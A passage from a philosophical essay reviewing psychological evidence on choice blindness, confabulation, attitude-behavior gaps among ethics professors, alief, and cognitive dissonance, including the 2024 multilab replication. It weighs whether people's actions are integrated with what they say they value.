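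Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) report the results in more detail in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* Participants spotted about a third of the reversed principles immediately and claimed afterwards to have noticed another 8 percent. They immediately spotted nearly half of the reversed statements about current issues. The more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice its reversal, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

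Some participants may have just lost track of the wording. A negative is easy to overlook in an abstract statement, and participants who noticed something strange often supposed that they had misread the statement the first time. The experimenters guarded against this by summarizing each view back to the participant ("So you do agree that...?"), so a person who then defended the reversed view at least understood what she was defending.

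Whether someone who contradicts herself in a survey is wrong about what she values depends on how much her answers reveal. Someone who cares about innocent people might agree that harming them is sometimes permissible because she is thinking of a war against an aggressor. Ten minutes later she might say that they should never be harmed because she is thinking of a bombed village. Her answers contradict each other, but the same concern could lie behind both. The survey recorded people's judgments, not what they felt about the innocent or what they would do for them. So it is good evidence that many people hold their moral opinions loosely, but weaker evidence that they don't know what they care about.

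In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues used political statements to test whether the new opinions last, and Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe the results. A participant might strongly agree that all elementary school students should be offered free help with homework, and then be told that she had strongly agreed that none should. Participants accepted about half of these false reports. One group only acknowledged the altered answer, while another had to give reasons for it. Both groups' opinions moved toward the false answer, and the change was still there a week later. The change was much larger among those who had given reasons. Opinions on statements that the experimenters hadn't altered stayed about the same.

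This study is more troubling than the survey because the trick still affected what participants thought about schools a week later. A participant who now opposes homework help is no longer wrong about her opinion, but she doesn't know that an experimenter gave it to her. Her values may not have changed, though. Free homework help is a means to an end, and she could change her mind about it without caring any less about children's education. People may also have accepted the false answers mainly on subjects that mattered little to them, in which case it isn't fair to compare how much those opinions changed with how stable their other opinions were.

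The evidence is mixed on whether people who care more are better at noticing a swap. In the 2012 survey, politically active participants were better at spotting reversals on current issues, but Strandberg and colleagues did not find this. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that the personal relevance of a choice made no difference. None of these experiments swapped anything comparable to a twenty-year friendship, and it is hard to imagine one that could.

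### Why people don't just say "I don't know"

If people often don't know why they chose something, it is odd that they rarely say so. Nisbett and Wilson propose that we infer our own reasons much as we infer other people's, by asking what would plausibly lead someone to respond that way. On this view, a confabulation is an ordinary inference that happens to be wrong. For example, people may say they chose a pair of stockings for its sheerness when its position on the table influenced them, because sheerness is a more plausible reason for liking stockings.

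Keeling thinks this leaves out an important difference, that people seem more eager to find good reasons for themselves than for others. In one experiment she discusses, pairs of people took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenters told one member of each pair that he had done well and the other that he had done badly. Those told they had done well thought better of the test. After learning about self-serving bias, participants were more likely to see it in their partner's opinion of the test than in their own. This would be surprising if we used the same method to explain ourselves and others. Keeling admits that nobody has directly tested whether people confabulate reasons more readily for themselves than for others.

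In studies by Wilson and his colleagues, people gave reasons even after the experimenters told them that no one would read what they wrote. This is evidence against another common explanation of confabulation, that people are embarrassed to admit ignorance.

Keeling proposes instead that people feel obliged to know their reasons. If you say you prefer the branded yogurt, others expect you to mention its flavor. They would think something was wrong with your preference if you said the advertising made it look sophisticated, even if that were true. Keeling argues that we want to have met this obligation, and that this desire biases how we treat the evidence. A shopper gives weight to the thought that sheerness is a good reason for choosing stockings, and overlooks that she doesn't remember noticing any sheerness.

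If Keeling is right, confabulation is partly a sign that people care about being integrated. That is close to what the normative version of the criterion requires, since the shopper at least accepts that her preferences should rest on reasons. But she invents a reason, as Helen's twin did with her story about farms. Keeling's account therefore helps explain why people's self-descriptions are more coherent than the causes of their behavior, but it gives no reason to think those causes will become more coherent. It is also difficult to test, because Keeling allows that the desire to be integrated might be only a tendency.

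A rival view is that confabulations are mainly arguments. When we ask someone why she holds an opinion, she may hear a challenge to defend it and answer by trying to justify it. Moscovitch's patient, for example, was answering an objection, not claiming that he had once noticed his children were adopted and concluded that he must be a newlywed. The same goes for people who keep a moral judgment after each of their reasons for it has failed. Keeping it would be strange if those reasons were only reports of how they had reached the judgment.

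This view draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning serves mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. That would explain why people look for support for what they already think and don't examine that support very hard. It would also explain private confabulation without assuming a desire to satisfy an obligation, since it is useful to have a defense ready before anyone asks for one.

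The argumentative view weakens the human half of the objection to the integration criterion in one way. If a shopper says "it's sheerer" to defend her choice and not to report its cause, she has not made an error about the cause. She may be wrong about the stockings, but her answer tells us little about how well she knows herself. But many answers do sound like reports. "I chose her because she had dark hair" describes why a past choice was made, and shoppers who were only defending their choice would have had no need to deny that the position of the stockings affected it.

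In another way, the view supports the critic. If people can defend whatever they take their position to be, then a good defense is poor evidence that the position matters to them. The participants who argued well for the reverse of their own moral opinions illustrate this. They come close to being the fluent rationalizers described in the half of the objection about machines.

### Whether the shoppers had the reasons they gave

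Sandis thinks that psychologists have misdescribed much of this evidence. He distinguishes the considerations a person acts on from the causes that lead her to act on them. Confusing the two is like inferring that mad cow disease was a cow's reason for dying because it was the reason the cow died. In his main example, Professor Moody grades essays according to his mood without realizing it. On a bad day, he marks an essay down because a reference to Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian, though on a good day he might have found it imaginative. Sandis says that Moody's reason is that the essay seems pedestrian. His mood explains why it seems that way, but it would be wrong to call the mood his real reason.

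In the stockings study, people may have chosen the right-most pair because its position made it seem sheerer. They would then be wrong about the stockings and unaware of the effect of position, but right about their reason. This is more plausible given that Nisbett and Wilson asked which pair was the best quality, since "it was on the right" would be a ridiculous reason to give for a judgment of quality.

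Keeling finds it hard to believe that identical stockings looked different from the start. She adds that even if they did, the shoppers gave sheerness too much importance in their explanations. Nisbett himself later made a similar point with Lee Ross. They conceded that the shoppers may have had the reasons they gave, but called the shoppers' causal analysis "inadequate or incomplete."

Sandis cites some supporting evidence from a marketing study in which women tried three boxes of detergent for several weeks and reported which was best for delicate clothes. The boxes differed only in color. Women complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and sometimes that it had ruined their clothes. They said the detergent in the blue box left clothes dirty. So identical products can seem different to people who have used them. Still, a bright yellow box suggests strength, whereas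 it is hard to see how being on the right suggests sheerness. Someone could test Sandis's reading by asking people to rate the sheerness of each pair before they chose.

This dispute matters a good deal for whether the shoppers lacked causal integration. If Sandis is right, the shopper's concern for quality helped produce her choice, through a false belief about which pair was better. The most famous example of people giving false reasons would then be a case in which a value influenced a choice as it should, but on bad information. If Keeling is right, her concern for quality played a part only afterwards, when she had to explain her choice.

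Sandis accepts that people sometimes confabulate. Those who defend choosing a photograph they had actually rejected had no reason for choosing it, and he suggests that they assume they must have had one. He denies only that such cases show we are systematically wrong about our reasons. That seems fair for the photographs, but it is less reassuring about hiring. In Sandis's own example, Frank is biased against women without knowing it, and hires Arno because he wrongly believes that Arno types faster than Maureen. Frank reports his reason correctly. But if he also says that he values fairness, we should want to know why his belief about typing favored the man, and his reason doesn't explain that.

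### Changing one's mind without noticing

Sandis treats the swapped photographs as a case of confabulation, but Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett argue that choice blindness is something different. Suppose Anna picks chocolate ice cream because her sister did, but says it is her favorite flavor. She knows what she chose but is wrong about why, so she is confabulating. Suppose instead that Anna asks for chocolate, and her mother mishears and asks why she chose vanilla. Anna sincerely replies that vanilla is more delicate. Either she is mistaken about her choice, or she has changed her mind without noticing and is giving her reasons for now preferring vanilla.

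Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think that people have often changed their minds. They argue that we should believe sincere reports unless we have a good reason not to, but this argument is weak here because the experiments themselves give reason for doubt. Their better argument is that people later act on the new preference. Participants who chose again between the same two faces tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending, and the new political opinions in the study by Strandberg and colleagues lasted at least a week.

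Giving reasons made the change in those political opinions larger, so it probably helped to create the new opinions rather than just describe them. A participant's account of what she thinks might therefore be false when she starts explaining herself and become true by the time she finishes.

If people do change their minds in this way, they are not misreporting their attitudes. Their judgments and self-descriptions may fit together well at any given moment, but they aren't stable. Valuing has to last, so an attitude that a stranger can reverse with a trick survey is a doubtful case of valuing. The human half of the objection needs evidence that people lack integration even in matters they plainly value. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett go further than their evidence allows when they call it illusory to believe that we have "strong values," because experiments with faces, jams and survey answers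 can't show that people lack strong values about their marriage or religion.

They also discuss research on attachments people already had. Wilson and Dolores Kraft asked people to assess their dating relationships. Some then listed reasons why the relationship was going well or badly, while others did an unrelated task. Those who listed reasons changed their assessments. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that these people mentioned whatever was easy to put into words, then adopted an attitude to match. In related work with a follow-up interview, people who hadn't been asked for reasons were better at predicting what would become of their relationships.

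Unlike in the political study, giving reasons here did not seem to make the new attitude last. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think this may be because people already had their own attitudes about something that mattered to them. On that interpretation, the reasons changed what people said about their partners more than how they later treated them. If someone asked Ines to list her reasons for being friends with Ruth, she might also come up with a poor list, even believe it for an afternoon, and still ring Ruth that evening.

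## Attitudes that clash with behavior

Ines's list of reasons would be poor evidence of whether she values the friendship, and the phone call would be better. But conduct can also be evidence that people don't value what they say they value. Since the 1930s, psychologists have been finding attitude-behavior gaps, which are mismatches between the attitudes people report and what they do. If these gaps are wide and common, they would support the human half of the objection better than the confabulation experiments do, because they would suggest that people's stated values have little influence on their lives.

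### From LaPiere to the meta-analyses

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of open prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92 percent) said they would not.

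The study is weak evidence of a gap between attitudes and behavior. The clerk who welcomed the couple may not have been the person who answered the letter, and about half the establishments never replied. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the clerk had met two charming people with a white companion. Turning someone away is also harder in person than by letter. The psychologist Donald Campbell later argued that a mildly prejudiced manager could therefore refuse by letter but accept the guests in person without being inconsistent.

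Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have commonly misinterpreted LaPiere, who may not have been trying to show a gap between attitudes and behavior. He thought a person's true attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, and he complained that questionnaires fail to measure it. His view is close to the surface account of valuing, on which the managers' replies would be bad evidence about their attitudes.

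In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies that had measured attitudes and behavior in the same people. The correlations were rarely above 0.3 and often near zero. If half of a population favors giving blood and half gives it, a correlation of 0.3 means that 65 percent of those in favor give blood, compared with 35 percent of the rest. With a correlation of zero, both figures would be 50 percent. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them. Frymier and Nadler (2017) write in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* that his article caused "a real fracas among scholars."

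One study from this period asked white women whether they would be willing to pose for a photograph with a black man, and later asked them to do so for what they believed was a real integration campaign. Fifty-nine percent responded differently the second time, and the difference was greatest among the women who had expressed the most positive attitudes.

Later reviews were more encouraging. *Attitudes and behavior* found that most studies report a positive relationship, large enough to suggest a causal link but too small for questionnaires to replace watching what people do. In 1995, Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.38. In the blood donation example, that would mean 69 percent against 31 percent.

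### Values and everyday acts

Most of these studies concern attitudes toward particular groups or policies, which are narrower than values. The most widely used theory of values in psychology, Shalom Schwartz's, treats them as general life goals, such as tradition or pleasure, that people rate by importance. Someone can rate a goal as important without feeling much about it, so a high rating is not quite the same as valuing in the philosophers' sense.

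Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that some values are much more closely related to behavior than others. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviors that express them. The relationship was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Benevolence, the value most like Ines's, means concern for the people close to us in this theory. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure may explain the weak relationships. Almost everyone visits a sick relative, including people who would rather not, so visiting doesn't distinguish people who care from people who feel obliged.

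Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, studied everyday behaviors that no one had selected for their connection to values. They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each of 209 ordinary things in the past year, and compared the answers with their ratings of nineteen values. Most correlations were weak. Valuing tradition correlated at 0.34 with praying, and valuing the freedom to develop one's own ideas correlated at 0.32 with buying books. But valuing equality, justice and protection for all people correlated at only 0.05 with giving money to charity.

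Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the relationship between a value and behavior strengthens as people rate the value more highly. If this is right, an average correlation understates how closely people follow the values they care about most, which are also the ones that matter most for the objection.

None of these correlations measures integration directly, because a correlation compares people with one another. Suppose all the parents in a town love their children and feed them because they love them. Love and feeding wouldn't correlate, since neither would vary, yet every parent would have causal integration. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with many people acting on what they value, but it doesn't show that they do.

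### Ethics professors and their dinners

Professional ethicists are a good group to check for consistency, since their work is thinking about how to live. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, at universities in five American states. They asked the professors how morally good or bad various kinds of conduct were, and then what they did themselves. The questions about meat covered only meat from mammals, such as beef and pork.

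| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| … among those who rated it bad | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| … among those who did not | 52% | 37% | 51% |
| Reported eating no meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |

The figures within each group in this study suggest that ethicists' opinions about meat are related to what they eat, although people often cite it as evidence that ethicists condemn meat and eat as much of it as everyone else. Ethicists who disapproved of eating meat were about half as likely as other ethicists to have eaten it the night before. Opinion made a similar difference among professors outside philosophy. Given a difference of that size, the ethicists' stricter opinions should have made them about eleven percentage points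 less likely than those professors to have eaten meat, and they were eight points less likely. Philosophers who weren't ethicists were the exception, because they ate little meat even when they saw nothing wrong with it.

Still, more than a quarter of the ethicists who disapproved of eating meat had eaten it at their last dinner. Some resemble Helen, who cries at slaughterhouse footage and orders beef. Others may have thought eating meat only slightly bad, or objected only to factory farming. And because the question was about eating meat regularly, some may have disapproved of that but eaten it rarely. None of the twelve respondents who gave meat-eating the worst possible rating had eaten meat at their last dinner.

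The professors' answers about email are more troubling. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent them up to three messages that appeared to come from students. Most professors had said it was bad not to answer students consistently, and they replied to 63 percent of the messages, compared with 61 percent for those who saw nothing bad in it. About half claimed to answer every student email, but of the 122 in this group who had received all three messages, only 31 percent had answered them all. A few professors said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognized, which may account for part of the difference.

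With all three groups combined, the correlation between professors' moral opinions about email and the share of emails they said they answered was 0.26, but their opinions did not detectably predict the replies they actually sent. This is the pattern one would expect if verbal coherence is easier to achieve than causal integration. A professor who thinks that answering students matters tends to describe herself as someone who answers them, whether or not she does. Studies that rely on self-reports, including the one about meat and much of the research on values, therefore probably make people look more consistent than they are.

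A moral opinion can fail to predict conduct for a more innocent reason. Among professors outside philosophy, 91 percent of those who thought it bad not to keep in monthly contact with one's mother had been in contact with theirs within the past two weeks, compared with 86 percent of those who thought it neutral or good. Presumably most of the second group called because they loved their mothers or enjoyed talking to them. Their opinion about duty made little difference to what they did, but that is no reason to doubt that they valued their mothers.

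Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined all the measures from this survey and found that attitude and conduct correlated at 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. They also pooled seventeen comparisons of moral conduct, from overdue library books to trash left at conferences, and found that ethicists fell short of the norm 30.1 percent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 percent.

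*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter opinions and also reported eating less meat. The original finding about meat, which people remember best, therefore did not replicate.

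### Why a single act is weak evidence

A weak link between an attitude and one act can mean that the attitude is weak, or that the researcher measured one more specifically than the other. In the 1970s, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts behavior well only when the two are equally specific about the action, its object, the setting and the time. A well-known study of women's use of birth control pills supports this. Women's attitudes toward birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years. The correlation rose to 0.32 for attitudes toward the pill, and to 0.57 for attitudes toward using the pill during those two years.

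The professors' answers about charity follow the same pattern. How good they thought it was to give away a tenth of one's income did not correlate with how much they gave. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust asked what percentage a typical professor should give, the answers correlated with actual giving at 0.33 among ethicists and 0.62 among professors outside philosophy. Some may have decided what was reasonable by looking at what they already gave.

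Specificity helps attitude research more than it helps a theory of valuing. A woman's attitude toward taking the pill for the next two years is close to a plan, so it isn't surprising that it predicts what she does. Values, however, are general by nature. Nobody would say that Helen values ordering the lentils on Tuesday. If only attitudes that narrow predicted conduct, values would have little influence on it.

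The better defense of general values is that single acts are noisy. Whether Helen orders beef tonight depends on what is on the menu, how hungry she is and what her friends are having. Over many different acts, these influences tend to cancel out, while the effect of her concern for animals accumulates. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let r be the correlation between an attitude and one act, ρ the average correlation between one act and another, and k the number of acts. The correlation between the attitude and average conduct is then

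r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

We can derive the formula by scaling the attitude and each act to have a variance of 1, where variance measures how much people differ. Each act's shared variation with the attitude is then r, so the shared variation for the sum of k acts is kr. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ, because each act contributes 1 and each pair of acts contributes twice their correlation, ρ. Dividing kr by the square root of this variance gives the correlation between the attitude and the sum, which simplifies to the formula.

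Suppose r is 0.2, about the size of the link between the professors' opinions on meat and their last dinner, and the acts are only loosely related to one another, with ρ = 0.1. For twenty acts, the top of the fraction is 0.89 and the bottom is 1.70, so the attitude's correlation with average conduct is about 0.53. An attitude that accounts for 4 percent of the variation in a single act would therefore account for about 28 percent of the variation in the average. However many acts we add, the correlation can't rise above r/√ρ, which here is 0.63.

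Real data show the same effect. In the 1970s, Russell Weigel and Lee Newman measured townspeople's concern for the environment, then gave them chances to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. Concern correlated at about 0.3 with the typical single act and at 0.62 with all fourteen acts combined. Skimina and colleagues found a smaller gain from combining acts. Valuing tradition correlated at 0.37 with the act most closely related to it and at 0.45 with the ten most closely related acts combined. They picked those ten acts because they had the highest correlations in the same data, so part of the 0.45 is probably due to chance.

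The value of ρ matters as much as the number of acts. Helen's dinners are much alike, since someone who orders beef on Monday will probably order it on Thursday out of habit. If ρ were 0.5, even a thousand dinners would raise the correlation only to about 0.28. Counting them as a thousand separate pieces of evidence against Helen therefore overstates the evidence. We would learn more from twenty different kinds of act, including her donations, what she buys, how she votes and what she does about an injured bird. We should be equally cautious about judging a language model by a single choice that conflicts with its stated values.

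Even a correlation of 0.53 doesn't prove that the value causes the behavior. Some people may support animal charities because their families do, and say they care about animals for the same reason. Averaging removes the effect of accidents such as the menu, but not the effect of an upbringing that shapes both what people say and what they do.

### Fully valuing, partly valuing and alief

Noise can't explain a clash that recurs whenever a person is in the same situation. Bioethics Today's *Welcoming the Concept of Alief to Medical Ethics* describes a woman who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent, but grades exams of the same quality differently depending on the student's race. She may not know she is doing it, so it need not be weakness of will. Such a clash doesn't always discredit a person. Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape slavery, but stays loyal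 to him.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel would place her between believing in racial equality and not believing in it, like the math teacher who overestimates boys. He adds a practical argument in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017). Someone who agrees that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but treats waiters with contempt, doesn't fully believe it. Defining belief so that agreement is enough would draw our attention away from how we treat the waiters, which he thinks matters more than what we endorse.

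Applied to valuing, the in-between view is the graded version of the integration criterion, on which Helen partly values the welfare of animals. That fits her well, but *Dissonance and Irrationality* (2014) objects that in harder cases the view doesn't capture the conflict inside the person, and proposes that the person has two contradictory beliefs. Someone halfway between two opinions need not feel torn, whereas a teacher who discovered her own bias probably would. Moore and Botterill add that a theory of beliefs as inner representations can also explain in-between cases, so these cases don't favor Schwitzgebel's theory.

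Another difficulty is explaining how beliefs and values cause people's actions, as we ordinarily think they do. If valuing animals is just being disposed to act and feel in certain ways, it is not obvious how it could also cause the acts. Schwitzgebel admits in *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015) that this has bothered him since he first proposed the account. Anyone who combines the surface account with a demand for causal integration faces the same problem.

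Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) explains many of these clashes without supposing that the belief is weak. It introduces "alief," a state in which a way of seeing something, a feeling and an urge to act are linked by association, so that the right surroundings set off all three. A tourist on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believes that it will hold her, but the sight of the drop makes her see danger, feel afraid and want to step back. On this view, the woman who grades unfairly does believe in racial equality, but she also has an alief, probably acquired by habit, that affects how she reads the exams.

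Philosophers disagree about whether we need a new mental state to explain this. *Resisting Aliefs* (Kwong 2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The tourist might just be unsure about the glass. It is also unclear what distinguishes an alief from a belief if both can represent the same thing, such as the walkway being dangerous. If the only difference is that the belief fits what the person says and the alief doesn't, calling the state an alief describes the clash without explaining it.

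The two views lead to different verdicts under the integration criterion. On Schwitzgebel's view, a lasting clash reduces how far a person values something, whereas on a view like Gendler's, she may value it fully while an automatic response interferes. The second verdict is more lenient, but it could excuse almost any conduct unless we have independent evidence that the response is automatic. An alief should depend on its trigger, so if the woman graded fairly once the names were hidden, that would support Gendler's explanation. But hiding the names would also keep an ordinary prejudiced belief from affecting her grades. A better test would be whether she still marked some students down after taking time to compare the exams side by side.

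This explanation doesn't fit Helen's dinners well. The smell of a steak may set off an urge to eat it, but she also plans the meal, drives to the restaurant and orders at leisure. An alief more plausibly explains why a shopper recoils from a spider he believes is harmless than why someone books a table at a steakhouse days in advance.

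## Cognitive dissonance and rationalization after the fact

Helen knows that she cares about animals and that she has booked a table at a steakhouse. Leon Festinger, the American psychologist who proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, would have expected her to try to resolve the conflict. She could cancel the table or decide that one dinner hardly matters. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of Paul, who might convince himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals. Helen's twin tells a similar story about farms.

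If Festinger was right, people often change their attitudes to fit what they have already done. That would support the human half of the objection to the integration criterion, because an attitude that changes to match whatever a person has just done isn't guiding what she does. Most psychology textbooks present the theory, but recent work has undermined several of the studies behind it.

### A dollar for a lie

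Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, explain the theory through a man who privately believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. His knowledge of what he believes is dissonant with his knowledge of what he said. His knowledge of why he said it, such as a threat or a payment, is consonant with having said it. If D is the sum of the dissonances and C the sum of the consonances, the total amount of dissonance depends on

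D / (D + C)

The theory has no units for these quantities, but invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose the lie contributes a D of 4. A small payment with a C of 1 gives a ratio of 0.8, and a large payment with a C of 6 gives 0.4. The better-paid liar therefore has less dissonance to reduce and less reason to start believing his lie. Another psychologist, Herbert Kelman, had instead expected a bigger reward to produce a bigger change of opinion.

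To test the idea, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, and another half hour giving quarter turns to 48 square pegs. The experimenter then pretended a hired helper had failed to turn up. He offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to take the helper's place and tell the next participant the tasks had been fun. This participant was a woman secretly working for the experimenters. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what anyone had been paid asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

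Students who had told no lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average, those who had lied for twenty dollars rated them −0.05, and those who had lied for one dollar rated them +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that one dollar was too little to justify the lie, so these last students had persuaded themselves that what they had said was nearly true.

Festinger and Carlsmith excluded eleven of the original 71 students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group, which left only twenty in each group. Some of the eleven had suspected the purpose of the payment, some had refused it, and two had told the woman that the tasks were boring. These may well have been the students least willing to pretend, so excluding them could have made the one-dollar group look more easily swayed than it was.

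### Two rival explanations

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem explained the result without appealing to discomfort. He proposed that people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A student who got twenty dollars for telling a stranger that turning pegs is fun can explain his statement by the money, while a student who got one dollar may conclude that he quite enjoyed the pegs. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the students' attitudes, their guesses followed the same pattern.

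Bem's theory is less damaging to integration than it first appears. Helen might learn how much animals matter to her by noticing that she cries at slaughterhouse footage, and the concern she discovers could have guided her for years. The student in the one-dollar group misjudges his own attitude because an experimenter had arranged for him to say something he didn't think, which made his conduct misleading evidence.

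Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, agreed that people feel discomfort but argued that it comes mainly from conduct that threatens their idea of themselves as decent and sensible. In his view, the student is uneasy because he thinks of himself as honest and has just misled a stranger for a dollar. Someone who expected no better of himself would feel little unease. In a 1983 experiment by Claude Steele and Thomas Liu, people who had argued against their own opinion changed it less if they could first affirm a value important to them. Affirming the value did not remove the inconsistency, so the result fits Aronson's theory better than Festinger's.

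If Aronson is right, dissonance is partly a sign of valuing. Someone who didn't care about honesty would have no reason to feel bad about the lie. The student changes his opinion of turning pegs, which nobody would have said he valued, but his concern for honesty survives, at least as an emotion.

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether discomfort or self-observation explains why people change their attitudes to match their behavior. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a placebo before they wrote against their own views. Those who believed the pill would make them tense didn't change their opinions, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Three years later, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that Bem's process of self-observation operates when conduct departs only slightly from an attitude, and dissonance when it flatly contradicts one. This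 division is sensible, but the experiments were small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first had ten people per group, the second had eight, and one of the studies by Steele and Liu had six.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly asked people to write an essay arguing for something they opposed, rather than to tell a lie. Instead of varying the payment, they reminded some people that they were free to refuse and simply told others to write. On the usual version of the theory, people who felt free to refuse should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter. This procedure and the one with the pegs are both called induced compliance.

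In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a dissonance experiment with thirty students who opposed a ban on alcohol on their campus. Ten were reminded that they could refuse and then wrote in favor of the ban, ten were told to write in favor of it, and ten wrote against it. The first group changed their attitudes most. The effect was very large, with d = 2.40, compared with 0.43 for a typical effect in social psychology. Here d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, so a d of 2.40 would put the average member of one group above about 99 percent of the other group.

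Small experiments are prone to produce such figures. With n people in each of two groups, the usual test statistic is

t = d√(n/2)

With ten people per group, a result is statistically significant only if t exceeds about 2.1, which requires an observed d above 0.94. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier essay experiments, which averaged about seventeen people per group. At that size, the observed d has to exceed about 0.70. If journals preferred significant results, they would have published mostly large effects even if the true effect was small. Detecting a d of 0.43 four times out of five takes 86 people per group. None of the 104 experiments had that many, and none had a publicly registered analysis plan.

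In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered study for which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. At nearly all the universities, experimenters told students that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after being reminded that they could refuse, and a second group was instructed to write them. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. After exclusions, the main comparison included 3,822 students.

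| | Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | Argued for the policy on instruction | Wrote on a neutral topic, reminded they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
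| How uncomfortable they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no significant effect on their attitudes (−0.03 standard deviations). With this many participants, any real effect in the expected direction is probably smaller than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Students who argued for the policy under free choice did support it more than those who wrote on a neutral topic (d = 0.26), so the average member of the first group was more supportive than about 60 percent of the second. But the neutral group's support also rose by about half a point, so the essay itself accounts for only the other half point of the first group's rise. Both groups of essay writers remained firmly opposed to the policy.

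Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. The effect fits Festinger's original version, in which inconsistency is enough without choice. But the students may simply have persuaded themselves, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing. Researchers had proposed this explanation for similar results before Festinger published his theory. The neutral group thought of no arguments for higher fees, so the comparison can't separate self-persuasion from dissonance.

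Vaidis and colleagues think the students' feelings support dissonance theory, because neither Bem's theory nor self-persuasion requires discomfort, and the essay writers reported more of it. This shows that arguing against one's own view is unpleasant, but not that the unpleasantness changes anyone's mind. Among students who wrote under free choice, those who felt worse ended up less favorable to the policy. When the researchers controlled for discomfort, the gap between the essay writers and the neutral group widened, although it should have narrowed if discomfort had produced the change. The students who most disliked the idea of higher fees may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade, and the researchers hadn't designed the study to settle whether discomfort changes attitudes.

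### How free the students felt

The psychologists Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones object that the instructed students didn't feel forced. The students' average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. In that case, the experiment compared two groups with dissonance, and it is unsurprising that both changed their attitudes. The Harmon-Joneses repeat the point in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), and add that Croyle and Cooper's article reported two experiments, only one of which found the predicted attitude change.

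Sleegers and colleagues reply that high ratings didn't trouble earlier researchers. Among 61 experiments that reported how free people felt, nine had even higher ratings in the supposedly unfree group, and the researchers interpreted all nine as support for the theory. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the instructed students felt forced, and those nine experiments may have been too small to prove anything.

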